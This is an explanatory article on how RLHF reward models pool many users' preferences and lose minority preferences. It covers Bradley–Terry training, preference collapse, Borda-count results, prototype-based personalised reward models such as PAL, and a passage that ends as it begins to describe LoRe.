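# Representing many users' preferences in a language model, and how minority preferences are lost

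## How users' choices become training data for a reward model

Developers first train a large language model to continue text, using a very large collection of writing. A model with only this training makes a poor assistant, so they train it further on people's judgements of its answers. In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they choose, and developers use those predictions to train the first model.

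People often want different things from a chatbot, which makes the procedure harder to justify. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had people around the world rate answers from 21 language models. Among US participants, even the most popular model came first only 45% of the time when shown beside three others. Whose wishes the tuned model follows depends on how the reward model stores users' choices, which depends on the form those choices take.

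### From a choice to a score

A preference pair is a prompt, two responses to it, and a record of which response a user chose. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the prompt asks for three things a person needs for a successful job hunt. One response is in rhyming verse, and another is a numbered list in the voice of an experienced researcher. The pair records the user's choice but not the reason for it. Someone who picks the list may like lists, like the advice in it, or just dislike verse. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) calls this the problem of preference attribution.

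A reward model turns a pile of such pairs into a scoring rule. It is usually a language model with a different last layer, one that outputs a single number instead of the next word. Given a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, it returns a reward $r(x,y)$. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind, connects rewards to choices:

$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

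Two responses with equal rewards each have a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. The predictions depend only on the difference between rewards, so adding ten to every reward changes none of them, and a single reward is meaningful only in comparison with another.

Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With $y^+$ for the chosen response and $y^-$ for the rejected one, the loss to minimise is

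$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)\big)\Big]$$

where the average runs over all the pairs. For each pair the model scores both responses, and the training algorithm then nudges the parameters so that the chosen response gains on the rejected one. The strength of the nudge is one minus the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. A pair on which the chosen response already leads by 3 hardly moves anything (0.05), while a pair on which it trails by 3 pushes hard (0.95).

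When users disagree about the same two responses, their choices push the reward gap in opposite directions, and training settles where the pushes cancel. If 70 of 100 choices go to the list and 30 to the verse, the loss is lowest when the list's reward is higher by $\ln(70/30) \approx 0.85$. At that gap, the predicted probability of choosing the list is 70%.

The formula does not include any information about the user who made the choice. A reward model fitted this way to everyone's pairs is called a pooled reward. A personalised reward model also takes some representation $h$ of the user as input, so the score becomes $r(x,h,y)$. The loss can stay the same. Personalised methods differ largely in what they use for $h$ and how they obtain it.

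The finished reward has two main uses. In the first, it tunes the policy, the language model that writes the responses. The policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers normally subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, since a policy free to chase the score will find responses that the reward model overrates:

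$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

The other use leaves the policy alone. The policy writes several candidate responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the top one. This suits personalisation well, because a single policy can serve everybody while the scores differ from user to user. (Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, drops the separate reward model and fits the policy to the pairs directly, but it keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption.)

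### Many users, few pairs each

Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models, collects preference data that were not designed for personalisation. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a visitor types a question, receives answers from two anonymous models, votes for one, and only then learns which models they were. The release that Ryan and colleagues used has 33,000 conversations from 13,383 users, or about two and a half per user. They tried to write a short description of each user from past choices, but could do so for only 4,169 of 23,025 training entries because the rest came from people with too little history.

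Many feedback datasets do not record which user made each choice. Kirk and colleagues list missing annotator identifiers among the gaps in existing datasets. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EpiPersona*, count Arena and PRISM among the few public sources that record several choices per person across different conversations.

Without the identifier, noise and disagreement look the same. The 100 choices between the list and the verse could reflect noise if every user leans towards the list and picks it seven times in ten, depending on mood. The same user might then choose differently tomorrow. The choices could also reflect disagreement, with 70 users who always want the list and 30 who always want the verse, and who would choose the same way if asked again. The anonymous records are identical in the two cases, and so is the fitted lead of 0.85. That lead is a fair summary of each user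 if the cause is noise, but it describes none of them if the cause is disagreement. Telling the cases apart requires repeated choices by the same identified users.

Real data surely contain both careless choices and differences in taste. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that strong language models agreed with human judges over 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. The remaining disagreement could come from carelessness or taste, and an agreement rate can't distinguish between them.

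Kirk and colleagues concede that their rating scale adds some noise to each person's ratings. But they also compared people who had asked practically the same thing (seven religious and seven irreligious participants had all asked whether God exists) and found that differences between people persisted. I take that as good evidence of real disagreement, but it doesn't measure how much there is, because the models generated their replies live and so two participants rarely rated the same text.

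### Three meanings of "minority"

Researchers use the word "minority" for at least three things, and they do not pick out the same people.

The most familiar kind of minority is a demographic group. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting different samples of US participants choose one language model for everyone. Letting 100 white participants choose seemed to serve the population better on average than letting a representative sample of 100 choose, but it left non-white participants worse off.

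Zhao and colleagues mean a rarely held pattern of preferences. They measure rarity by the support rate. For each of a user's $n$ pairs, find the share of the other users who would rank the two responses the same way, and call these shares $a_1, \dots, a_n$. The support rate is their average:

$$\text{support rate} = \frac{a_1 + a_2 + \cdots + a_n}{n}$$

The score ranges from 0, when no other user shares any of the user's choices, to 1, when every other user shares all of them. The calculation does not use age, ethnicity or country.

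A user's support rate also changes little when they dissent on only one question. Suppose a user has 20 pairs, and 90% of other users share their choice on 19 of them but only 5% share it on the last. The user's support rate is 0.86, compared with 0.90 for someone with no unpopular choices. By that measure, the dissenter looks like an ordinary member of the majority, however much the one question matters to them.

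Here "minority preference" means a rare pattern of preference, whether or not the people who hold it form a demographic group. This sense most closely matches how training works, because the loss depends on how many pairs favor each preference and doesn't take anyone's ethnicity as an input. The reward model can therefore fit a member of a small ethnic group who likes what most users like better than a member of the largest group who wants everything in verse. The two senses overlap where groups differ in taste, but Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, stress that people of similar background still differ meaningfully, and that a demographic label is a poor guide to why any one person holds a view.

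Minorities in the rare-pattern sense are harder to identify than demographic groups, which a questionnaire can record. Calculating the support rate requires knowing how every user would judge every other user's pairs, and no sizeable real dataset contains all these judgments. Simulated users can provide them, which largely explains why the most direct measurements of minority accuracy come from simulations.

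### The four datasets

PRISM is the richest of the real preference datasets. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries, and collected 8,011 conversations in late 2023. They asked each participant to hold six conversations: two on any topic, two on something related to their values, and two on something controversial where they live. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The conversation then continued with only the top-rated model, which gave two replies for the participant to rate at each turn. Every rating is linked to a pseudonymous identifier and a detailed profile of the participant. The sample still leans white, Western and educated.

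Ryan and colleagues turned ratings into pairs by comparing every two responses within a turn, which yields six pairs from four responses, and dropping pairs whose scores were less than 10% apart. They then built a benchmark, PersonalRewardBench, by filtering both PRISM and Chatbot Arena. They kept users with at least five pairs, used a language model to pick out prompts on which personal taste could matter, and kept only the pairs on which five language-model judges strongly disagreed. That left 723 PRISM users and 131 Arena users. The last filter makes the benchmark deliberately hard by removing comparisons that nearly everyone would get right. Accuracies on it therefore look low and should not be compared with those on unfiltered data.

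In *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) simulated users by combining existing reward models. They took 10,402 open-ended prompts, collected eight responses to each from strong models of the time, and scored every response with ten reward models. Each simulated user is a set of ten weights, and the user's reward for a response is the weighted sum of its ten scores. The weights are drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random proportions that add up to one. Its concentration parameter $\alpha$ controls how much users differ. When $\alpha$ is small, each user relies mostly on one reward model, and when it is large, all users weight the ten models similarly.

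The more common way to simulate people is to have a language model play them. *PRISM-X* (2026) gave GPT-4o the demographics, values and self-written instructions of PRISM participants and had it rank responses in their place. Zollo and colleagues object that persona prompts produce too little disagreement. When 500 written personas voted, one response won a majority on close to 90% of prompts, compared with about half when the paper's weighted users voted. Zollo and colleagues do not claim that their weighted users closely resemble real people.

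To study minorities, Zhao and colleagues used a much smaller version of PersonalLLM, with 100 users and 20 training pairs and 20 test pairs for each. Every pair contained the user's best and worst responses. They defined the minority as the 15% of users with the lowest support rates, or 15 users. They also set $\alpha$ to 0.001. Zollo and colleagues had already found that users cluster tightly around the ten reward models at 0.01, so the 100 users probably have about ten distinct sets of preferences.

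The Domain-Specific Preference (DSP) dataset is simpler still. *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023) used ChatGPT to produce preferred responses for four domains, which were academy, business, entertainment, and literature and art. Zhao and colleagues added the plain, unstyled response as a fifth type and simulated 500 users with 20 pairs each. They assigned 60% of the users to academy, 25% to business, and 5% to each of the other three types, which form the minority. Each user always chooses the response in their own style over a random one of the other four, so a literature user would choose a verse about job hunting over any of the others.

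| Dataset, as used for evaluation | Users | Pairs per user | Real or simulated | Users in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, filtered | 723 | median 22 | real | unseen |
| Chatbot Arena, filtered | 131 | median 7 | real | unseen |
| PersonalLLM, small version | 100 | 20 for training, 20 for testing | simulated | seen |
| DSP, simulated population | 500 | 20 | simulated | seen |

These simulated users choose according to a fixed formula or a fixed style, so the two simulated datasets contain disagreement but no noise. PRISM and Arena contain both, in unknown proportions. A method that recovers rare preferences from twenty perfectly consistent choices may do worse with twenty choices made by a person.

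The last column of the table matters as much. A seen user is one whose choices were in the training data, so the model can have parameters specific to that user. Zhao and colleagues do this by learning a vector for each user identifier. An unseen user arrives after training, so the model has to rely on the few choices that user provides.

Ryan and colleagues split the data by user rather than by pair, with 40% of users for training, 10% for adjusting settings and 50% for testing. Zhang and colleagues used the same split and note that a test user's history and the choices to predict come from different conversations, so a model cannot score well just by matching a conversation to itself. The test set has 3,033 pairs to predict in PRISM but only 284 in Arena. With 284 pairs, an accuracy near 55% has a margin of error of almost six percentage points, and most differences between methods on Arena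 are smaller than that.

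## What one shared reward does to minority preferences

Suppose 100 users each compare the same two responses many times. Eighty of them choose response A over B with probability 0.9, and the other twenty choose B with probability 0.9. A developer fits one reward to all their choices and then tunes a policy on it. The twenty users lose something different at each step.

### Two steps, two losses

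Response A's share of all the choices is

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

so training settles on a reward gap of $\ln(0.74/0.26) \approx 1.05$ in A's favour, and the reward model predicts A for everyone. That prediction matches 90% of the majority's choices and 10% of the minority's. Over all 100 users the accuracy is 74%, which looks respectable, given that even a model with perfect knowledge of each user would reach only 90%.

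After the reward step, the gap still reflects B's 26% share of the choices, but it no longer shows who wanted what, as with the list and the verse.

Tuning then works on that gap. The objective from the previous section, expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL penalty, has an exact solution:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The tuned policy takes the starting model's probability for each response, multiplies it by an exponential of the reward, and divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. If the starting model writes A and B equally often, the odds of B become

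$$\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi(A)} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1.05}{\beta}\right) = \left(\frac{0.26}{0.74}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At $\beta = 1$ these are the odds in the original choices, and B has a probability of 0.26. Any smaller $\beta$ raises the odds to a higher power. B's probability falls to 0.11 at $\beta = 0.5$, to 0.005 at $\beta = 0.2$, and to about 0.00003 at $\beta = 0.1$, or roughly one response in 35,000. So the tuning step loses B's original share because of $\beta$, which developers choose mainly to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

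Using the reward to pick the best of several candidates, instead of to train the policy, doesn't help much. The user sees B only if every candidate is B. If the policy is equally likely to produce A or B, four candidates are all B one time in sixteen.

Even the policy at $\beta = 1$ does little for the twenty users. It gets no information about who is asking, so it writes B for 26% of requests, whether they come from these users or from the eighty who don't want it.

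### Preference collapse

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme form of the second loss, in which the tuned policy practically disregards what the minority prefers. They argue that better reward modelling can't fix this. Even an oracle reward that perfectly captures a 51% to 49% split between two responses scores the first very slightly higher, so a policy that simply maximises expected reward will write the first response every time.

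The KL penalty only partly prevents this, and it adds its own bias because the solution above multiplies by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which reflects the model's tendencies before any user preferences were collected. If the starting model writes B, which the minority prefers, 10% of the time instead of 50%, the tuned policy writes B less than 4% of the time even at $\beta = 1$.

Xiao and colleagues looked for a different penalty. They wanted the best policy to reproduce the shares that the reward implies, which means $\pi(y \mid x) = e^{r(x,y)} / \sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')}$. Writing down the conditions for an optimum and requiring this policy to satisfy them gives a differential equation for the unknown penalty. Apart from terms that don't affect the optimum, its solution leads to the objective

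$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

The average of $-\log \pi$ is the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its responses, so the objective now rewards varied responses. The entropy term has a weight of exactly one, with no $\beta$ to set, and the starting model no longer appears in the objective. In the 80/20 example, B gets its 26%.

The method worked badly when applied directly to text, because the entropy term rewards a policy for spreading probability over strings of words, most of which are gibberish. Xiao and colleagues measured perplexity, which is low when a model predicts the text well. For OPT-1.3B, a small language model, it was about 2,344 with the new objective and about 7 with ordinary RLHF. They then devised a conditional version that keeps the entropy term for meaningful responses and heavily penalises the rest. Compared with ordinary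 RLHF, this version reduced the divergence between the policy and the shares implied by the reward model from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

Those figures measure agreement with the reward model, not how accurately the reward model represents its users. Matching may also be undesirable for some requests. In the 80/20 example, always writing A gives 80 of 100 users the response they favour. Matching the shares does so for 68 on average, 64 from the majority and 4 from the minority, and chance determines who they are. Matching makes more sense when the request is about what people want. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, where the answer should depend on how many customers prefer each.

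### What a pooled reward counts

With only two responses, the pooled reward follows the larger share of choices. With three or more, it follows a less obvious rule, which Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's choices but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. The identity of the user is the main case here. They proved that a reward model trained on data with hidden context ranks responses by their Borda count, after a voting rule of the same name:

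$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \text{ chosen over } b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible responses, and $P$ is the probability for a randomly drawn user. A response's Borda count is its average win rate against all responses, counting a comparison with itself as one half. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any response any score.

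Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on the pooled reward therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but low-income students lose advice they may need to afford college.

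For example, suppose 80 high-income users choose the other content 70% of the time, and 20 low-income users choose the grant information 99% of the time. The other content wins 56% of all choices, so it gets the higher pooled reward. But under the Bradley–Terry model, each high-income user's reward is only 0.85 higher for the other content, while each low-income user's is 4.60 higher for the grant information. Averaged over all 100 people, the grant information's reward is higher by 0.24. The pooled reward doesn't reflect this because a choice probability can't go above 100%, so someone with a very strong preference for a response adds barely more to its winning rate than someone with a fairly strong one.

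It would be natural to conclude that pooling amounts to majority rule. A second example from Siththaranjan and colleagues shows otherwise.

| Response | Value to users | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 for 60% of users, 0 for the rest | 6 | 0.57 |
| b | 3 for 90% of users, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| c | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.33 |

Sixty percent of users choose a over b, and a has by far the highest average value. The pooled reward still ranks b first, because 90% of users choose b over c, while only 60% choose a over c. Without c in the data, the pooled reward ranks a first.

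The pooled reward depends on which responses people happened to compare. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) constructed a case in which raising a third response's share of the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. More data doesn't fix this. To see how often rankings could change this way, they estimated the rewards behind 1,519 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys and varied how often each option appeared in comparisons. The Borda ranking could change on 306 questions, about a fifth, and the top option could change on 136.

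Siththaranjan and colleagues also identified conditions under which pooling is harmless. If hidden differences between users spread the value of every response in the same way, and independently for each response, the pooled reward ranks responses by their average value. The condition fails when some responses divide people much more than others do, as happens when a minority has a strong and unusual preference.

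### The single-reward impossibility theorem

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, tried to put a lower limit on the harm to a group. They score each policy by the group's own reward minus the usual KL penalty. A group's alignment gap is the score of the best policy for that group minus the score of the policy tuned on the pooled reward. In the 80/20 example at $\beta = 1$, the gap is 1.16 for the minority and 0.10 for the majority. At $\beta = 0.1$, it is 2.20 for the minority and practically zero for the majority.

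The theorem says that the gap for a distinctive group cannot be zero. With the algebra of the proof carried through, the bound is

$$\text{gap} \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda}{64\,\beta^2 L} \left(\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta)}{D}\right)^{2}$$

Here $\eta$ is the group's share of the population. The quantity $\epsilon$ compares distances between groups' choice probabilities: it is how much further this group lies from some reference group than any other group does. The remaining symbols are constants of the model. $D$ limits the size of the numerical features that describe a response, $\lambda$ measures how varied those features are, and $L$ depends on the smallest probability that a policy gives to any response. (The published bound has no square on $\epsilon(1-\eta)$. The proof squares the distance between the pooled and the group's own reward parameters, however, and $\epsilon(1-\eta)$ is part of the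 lower limit on that distance, so it should be squared too.)

The assumptions are fairly strong. The reward must be a linear function of fixed features, the data must be unlimited, and every policy probability must be above some positive minimum. Exactly one group must also be furthest from the rest. Chakraborty and colleagues call that group the minority, though under their definition it could be the largest group. Its size matters little, since shrinking it from 20% of users to 1% raises $1-\eta$ only from 0.8 to 0.99.

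The term "impossibility" also overstates the result, which shows only a gap above zero between the shared policy and a policy built for one group alone. When two groups want opposite things, no single policy can match both groups' own policies, whatever reward the developer uses. The theorem therefore doesn't separate the gap caused by sharing one reward from the gap caused by sharing one policy.

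Chakraborty and colleagues' experiment with GPT-2 better separates the effect of pooling rewards from the effect of sharing one policy. The model wrote film reviews for a simulated majority of 80%, who wanted positive sentiment and didn't care about length, and a minority of 20%, who wanted brevity and didn't care about sentiment. A short, positive review would have satisfied both groups. The policy tuned on the pooled reward wrote positive reviews that were too long, while a policy tuned for whichever group was worse off wrote short, positive ones. The pooled reward therefore caused the failure here, since a single policy could satisfy both groups.

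They also tested a pooled reward model directly, on two groups of users simulated by GPT-4. One group wanted answers that an elementary school student could follow, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could. With equal numbers of users in training, accuracy was 66.8% for one group and 70.4% for the other. When the first group outnumbered the second ten to one, accuracy rose to 71.6% for the majority and fell to 42% for the minority, which is worse than chance. Weighted by group size, overall accuracy was about 69%, almost the same as before, so a developer who tracked only that average would not have noticed the drop for the minority.

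### The best single policy and the data it needs

A developer who serves everyone with one policy needs a rule for combining users' rewards. Shirali and colleagues asked which rules give a definite answer, and found that only weighted sums do. Adding ten to all of a user's rewards changes none of that user's predicted choices, so we can't infer from choices whether one user is better off than another. A rule that favours the worst-off group needs that comparison, so it can give different answers from the same data unless someone first decides how to put users on a common scale. A weighted sum doesn't need it, because the extra ten raises every response's total equally and leaves their order unchanged.

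Equal weight for each user gives the average reward, and the best single policy under that rule is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_u\big[r(x,y;u)\big]\right)$$

where $r(x,y;u)$ is the reward for users of type $u$. Shirali and colleagues call the weighting a social and policy question, and they allow that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more.

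The average reward helps minorities who care more than the majority does, as in the Pell Grant case, but in the 80/20 example the twenty users care exactly as much as the eighty. Each user's gap is $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$ in one direction or the other, so the average gap is $0.6 \times 2.20 = 1.32$. That is larger than the pooled gap of 1.05, so B's probability at $\beta = 1$ drops from 26% to 21%.

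Ordinary preference data can't reveal the average reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this for users who choose without noise, and Shirali and colleagues extended the proof to a broad family of choice models that includes Bradley–Terry. Without information about who made each choice, a developer can't even rank responses by average reward, however many pairs they collect.

A small amount of information about users goes some way. Shirali and colleagues need only pairs of choices with a record that the same person made both. In the 80/20 population, a random user asked twice picks A both times with probability

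$$0.8 \times 0.9^2 + 0.2 \times 0.1^2 = 0.65$$

If all users picked A 74% of the time, the figure would be $0.74^2 \approx 0.55$. The difference measures how much users disagree, which anonymous records don't contain. A model can learn these joint probabilities from a person's choices on different prompts, so nobody has to answer the same question twice. Shirali and colleagues use the estimate to approximately correct direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model.

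An exact version requires far more. Suppose every type of user labels every pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of all choosing A versus all choosing B equal the exponential of the sum of their reward gaps, so the unanimous cases are enough to calculate the average gap. But unanimity is rare. If the 80/20 population consisted of ten equally common types, eight for A and two for B, all ten would agree about 0.4% of the time. Shirali and colleagues proved that with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and reliably finds the best policy must discard every pair on which the types disagree.

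### Is pooling good enough?

The usual defence of a pooled reward is that it serves the average user and requires no data about individual users. Shirali and colleagues add two reasons for having a single policy: developers may be unable to tell what type of user they are serving, and a common standard may matter more than personal taste on questions of truth or safety.

The claim about the average user is roughly right. Shirali and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on choices by three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A pooled reward model agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and training on unanimous labels raised this only to 93.9%. Direct preference optimisation did much worse, but unanimous labels improved it by the same 4.3 points, from 67.4% to 71.7%. However, these users differed only in the length they preferred, and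 the Pell Grant example shows that the error can fall on the people with the most at stake.

Pooling choices without recording who made them requires less user data, but it removes the means of finding out when pooling has failed. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried to detect such failures from anonymous choices alone. Their reward model gives each response a spread of possible values instead of one score, and a response that wins about half the time against both strong and weak rivals gets a wide spread. They trained it on comparisons that annotators had judged for either helpfulness or harmlessness, without labeling which. The responses explained 53% of the variation in value, compared with 89% and 77% when they trained on each kind of comparison separately. The method can therefore reveal that something is missing, but it can't distinguish careless choices from a minority with different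 tastes. Shirali and colleagues also showed that standard estimation methods cannot reliably recover the amount of disagreement between users from anonymous data.

A pseudonymous label that links two choices by the same person is enough for the approximate correction, so developers don't need to collect names, ages or countries. For a more accurate result without discarding most of the data, Shirali and colleagues suggest training a separate reward model for each type of user, averaging the rewards, and relabelling the preference pairs with the average. Under this approach, even a developer who wants one policy for everybody would start with personalised reward models.

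## Users as blends of shared prototypes

Training a separate reward model for every user would take far more data than users provide. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual requirement at thousands of choices per model. The median user in the filtered PRISM data has 22 pairs. Most personalised reward models therefore share nearly all their parameters between users and fit only a few numbers for each person.

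The numbers that represent a user can be proportions. A few preference patterns, called prototypes, are learned in training, and each user is represented as a mixture of them, such as 70% of the first and 30% of the second.

### The ideal-point model

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, start from an idea that the psychologist Clyde Coombs published in 1950. Place every response at a point in some space, and give every user $u$ an ideal point $a_u$ in the same space. Of two responses, the user tends to choose the nearer one:

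$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \sigma\big(\lVert B - a_u\rVert^2 - \lVert A - a_u\rVert^2\big)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a particular reward, minus the squared distance from the user's ideal.

The model needs a space in which distance matches people's sense of similarity, and no such space is readily available for text. A language model can turn a response into an embedding, a long list of numbers, but two embeddings may be close because the responses share a topic, even though the user cares about tone. Locating a user in the space is also hard because an embedding may contain a thousand numbers, while the user may have made only ten choices.

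PAL handles the first difficulty by learning a map $f$ from embeddings to a new space, which all users share. It handles the second by allowing only ideal points that are blends of $K$ prototypes $p_1, \dots, p_K$:

$$a_u = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\, p_k, \qquad w_{u,k} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k} = 1$$

There are two versions. In model A, a user has one ideal for all prompts:

$$r_A(x,u,y) = -\lVert f(x,y) - f(a_u) \rVert^2$$

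In model B, the ideal depends on the prompt:

$$r_B(x,u,y) = \langle f(y),\, z_u(x) \rangle, \qquad z_u(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\, g_k(x)$$

Each prototype is now a function $g_k$ that turns a prompt into a direction, and a response earns a high reward by pointing the same way. Someone can then want a short answer to a factual question and a long one to a request for advice, as long as some blend of prototypes has that pattern. (The published formulas have the opposite sign, so the lower score wins.)

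The two models treat a user who is an even blend of two prototypes differently. Suppose one prototype represents a preference for verse and the other represents the exact opposite. In model A, with a simple map, the user's ideal is halfway between the two, so the user should like something mildly poetic. In model B, the two directions cancel, so every response gets a reward of zero and the user looks indifferent to everything. Neither model describes a person who enjoys both verse and lists but dislikes anything in between.

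Chen and colleagues recommend model B as the default. Model A came close in most of their tests, but it can take more engineering effort to train well.

### Training, and placing a new user

The map, the prototypes and the users' weights all start at random values. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random batch of pairs from all users' data.
2. For each pair, blend the prototypes using the current weights of the user who made the choice.
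3. Score both responses and compute the loss, which is small when the chosen response is well ahead.
4. Adjust the map, the prototypes and the weights to reduce the loss.

Every pair can move the map and the prototypes, but only a user's own pairs directly move that user's weights.

When a new user arrives, the map and the prototypes stay fixed, and the algorithm fits only the weights. Suppose the map reduces each summary to one number, with a short-summary prototype at −1 and a long-summary prototype at 1. A user with weight $w$ on the long prototype has an ideal of $2w - 1$. Between summaries at −1 and 1, the reward gap in favour of the long one is $4(2w-1)$. A user who picks the long summary in nine of ten such pairs gets a weight of 0.77, which makes this gap equal to $\ln 9$. Picking it six times out of ten gives a weight of 0.55, and ten out of ten gives 1.

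Until a new user makes a first choice, there is no data to fit, so Chen and colleagues suggest starting the user at the average of all seen users, much as a film service recommends popular titles to a new account. A user with rare preferences therefore starts with predictions based on other people's preferences and has to correct them by making choices.

### How well PAL was tested

The main language experiment used summaries of Reddit posts. Chen and colleagues used a variant of the dataset in which length alone decides each choice, instead of the original human choices. A majority of users prefer longer summaries and a minority prefer shorter ones. With two prototypes and ten pairs per new user, the larger version of model B reached 92.8% accuracy for seen users and 91.6% for unseen ones. A smaller version, which trained only a two-layer network on top of a frozen language model, reached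 79.5% and 74.7%.

The closest competing method, a personalised form of direct preference optimisation, scored about 91% for seen users and 55% for unseen ones. PAL's lead of 36 percentage points for unseen users is less impressive than it looks, because the competing method represents all of them by the same generic vector and so makes no use of the ten pairs.

The task was also close to the easiest possible test of personalisation. With two prototypes, a single number between 0 and 1 describes each user, and ten consistent choices are plenty to show whether a user prefers long or short summaries. The result is good evidence that fitting the weights alone works for a new user whose type of preference is already in the training data, but it provides no evidence about users with a new type of preference.

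PAL also did well on Pick-a-Pic, a large dataset of human choices between generated images, but personalisation can't explain this, because a version with one prototype, which treats all users identically, already beat the previous best model. The annotators followed a common set of instructions, and when different people labelled the same pair in the training data, they agreed 94% of the time. So Chen and colleagues added disagreement by tinting images and simulating one group that liked red and another that liked blue. In the most strongly divided version, PAL reached 95.2%, compared with 75.4% for a model without personalisation.

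Their theory supports the claim that new users need few pairs. For embeddings of $D$ numbers, $N$ seen users and $m$ choices from a new user, the expected extra loss for unseen users is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2 + DK^2}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{K}{m}}$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. The second term is the cost of locating the new user, and it grows with the number of prototypes instead of the length of the embedding. The first is the cost of learning the shared parts. With embeddings of 1,000 numbers it calls for something like a million seen users, though bounds of this kind are usually pessimistic. The proof assumes model A with a linear map, and pairs drawn uniformly from a sphere.

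"Extra loss" here means loss beyond that of the best possible set of prototypes, averaged over all users. If even the best prototypes fit 2% of users badly, those users' loss is part of the baseline, and the bound does not limit it.

### Users outside the prototypes

A blend of prototypes can fail to match a user's preferences. Suppose three prototypes are at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the map leaves every point unchanged, and a user's ideal is $(1,1)$. Blends of these prototypes fill the triangle between them, and $(1,1)$ lies outside it. The closest blend is $(0.5, 0.5)$.

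Suppose this user chooses between a response at $(1,1)$, exactly their ideal, and another at $(0,0)$. The squared distances from the true ideal are 0 and 2, so the user chooses the first with probability $\sigma(2)$, or 88%. The model measures from $(0.5, 0.5)$, where both squared distances are 0.5, so it predicts 50%.

Choosing different weights doesn't help. For a blend at $(a_1, a_2)$, the reward gap in favour of the response at $(1,1)$ is $2(a_1 + a_2) - 2$, which is never positive because $a_1 + a_2$ is at most 1 in the triangle. The predicted probability that the user prefers that response therefore never rises above 50%, however many choices the user makes.

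Moving the existing prototypes can be enough to cover a user they miss, without adding more. Three prototypes at $(0,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ would cover the user at $(1,1)$ as well as everyone the original three could describe. If the user's choices were in the training data, they would pull the prototypes outwards this way without making the model fit anyone else worse. So the danger is greatest for an unseen user whose preferences nobody in the training data shared. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL will not generalise to such users, and suggest that future versions keep learning new prototypes as people arrive.

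The outcome is less certain for a minority that appears in the training data. The map and the prototypes have limited capacity, and the loss mostly reflects users with common preferences. When it is difficult to fit both groups, the loss does little to favour the smaller one.

### Blending rewards instead of points

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, drop the ideal points and blend rewards directly. A network outputs $K$ scores for each response, and a user's reward is their weighted sum:

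$$r(x,u,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\, \phi_k(x,y)$$

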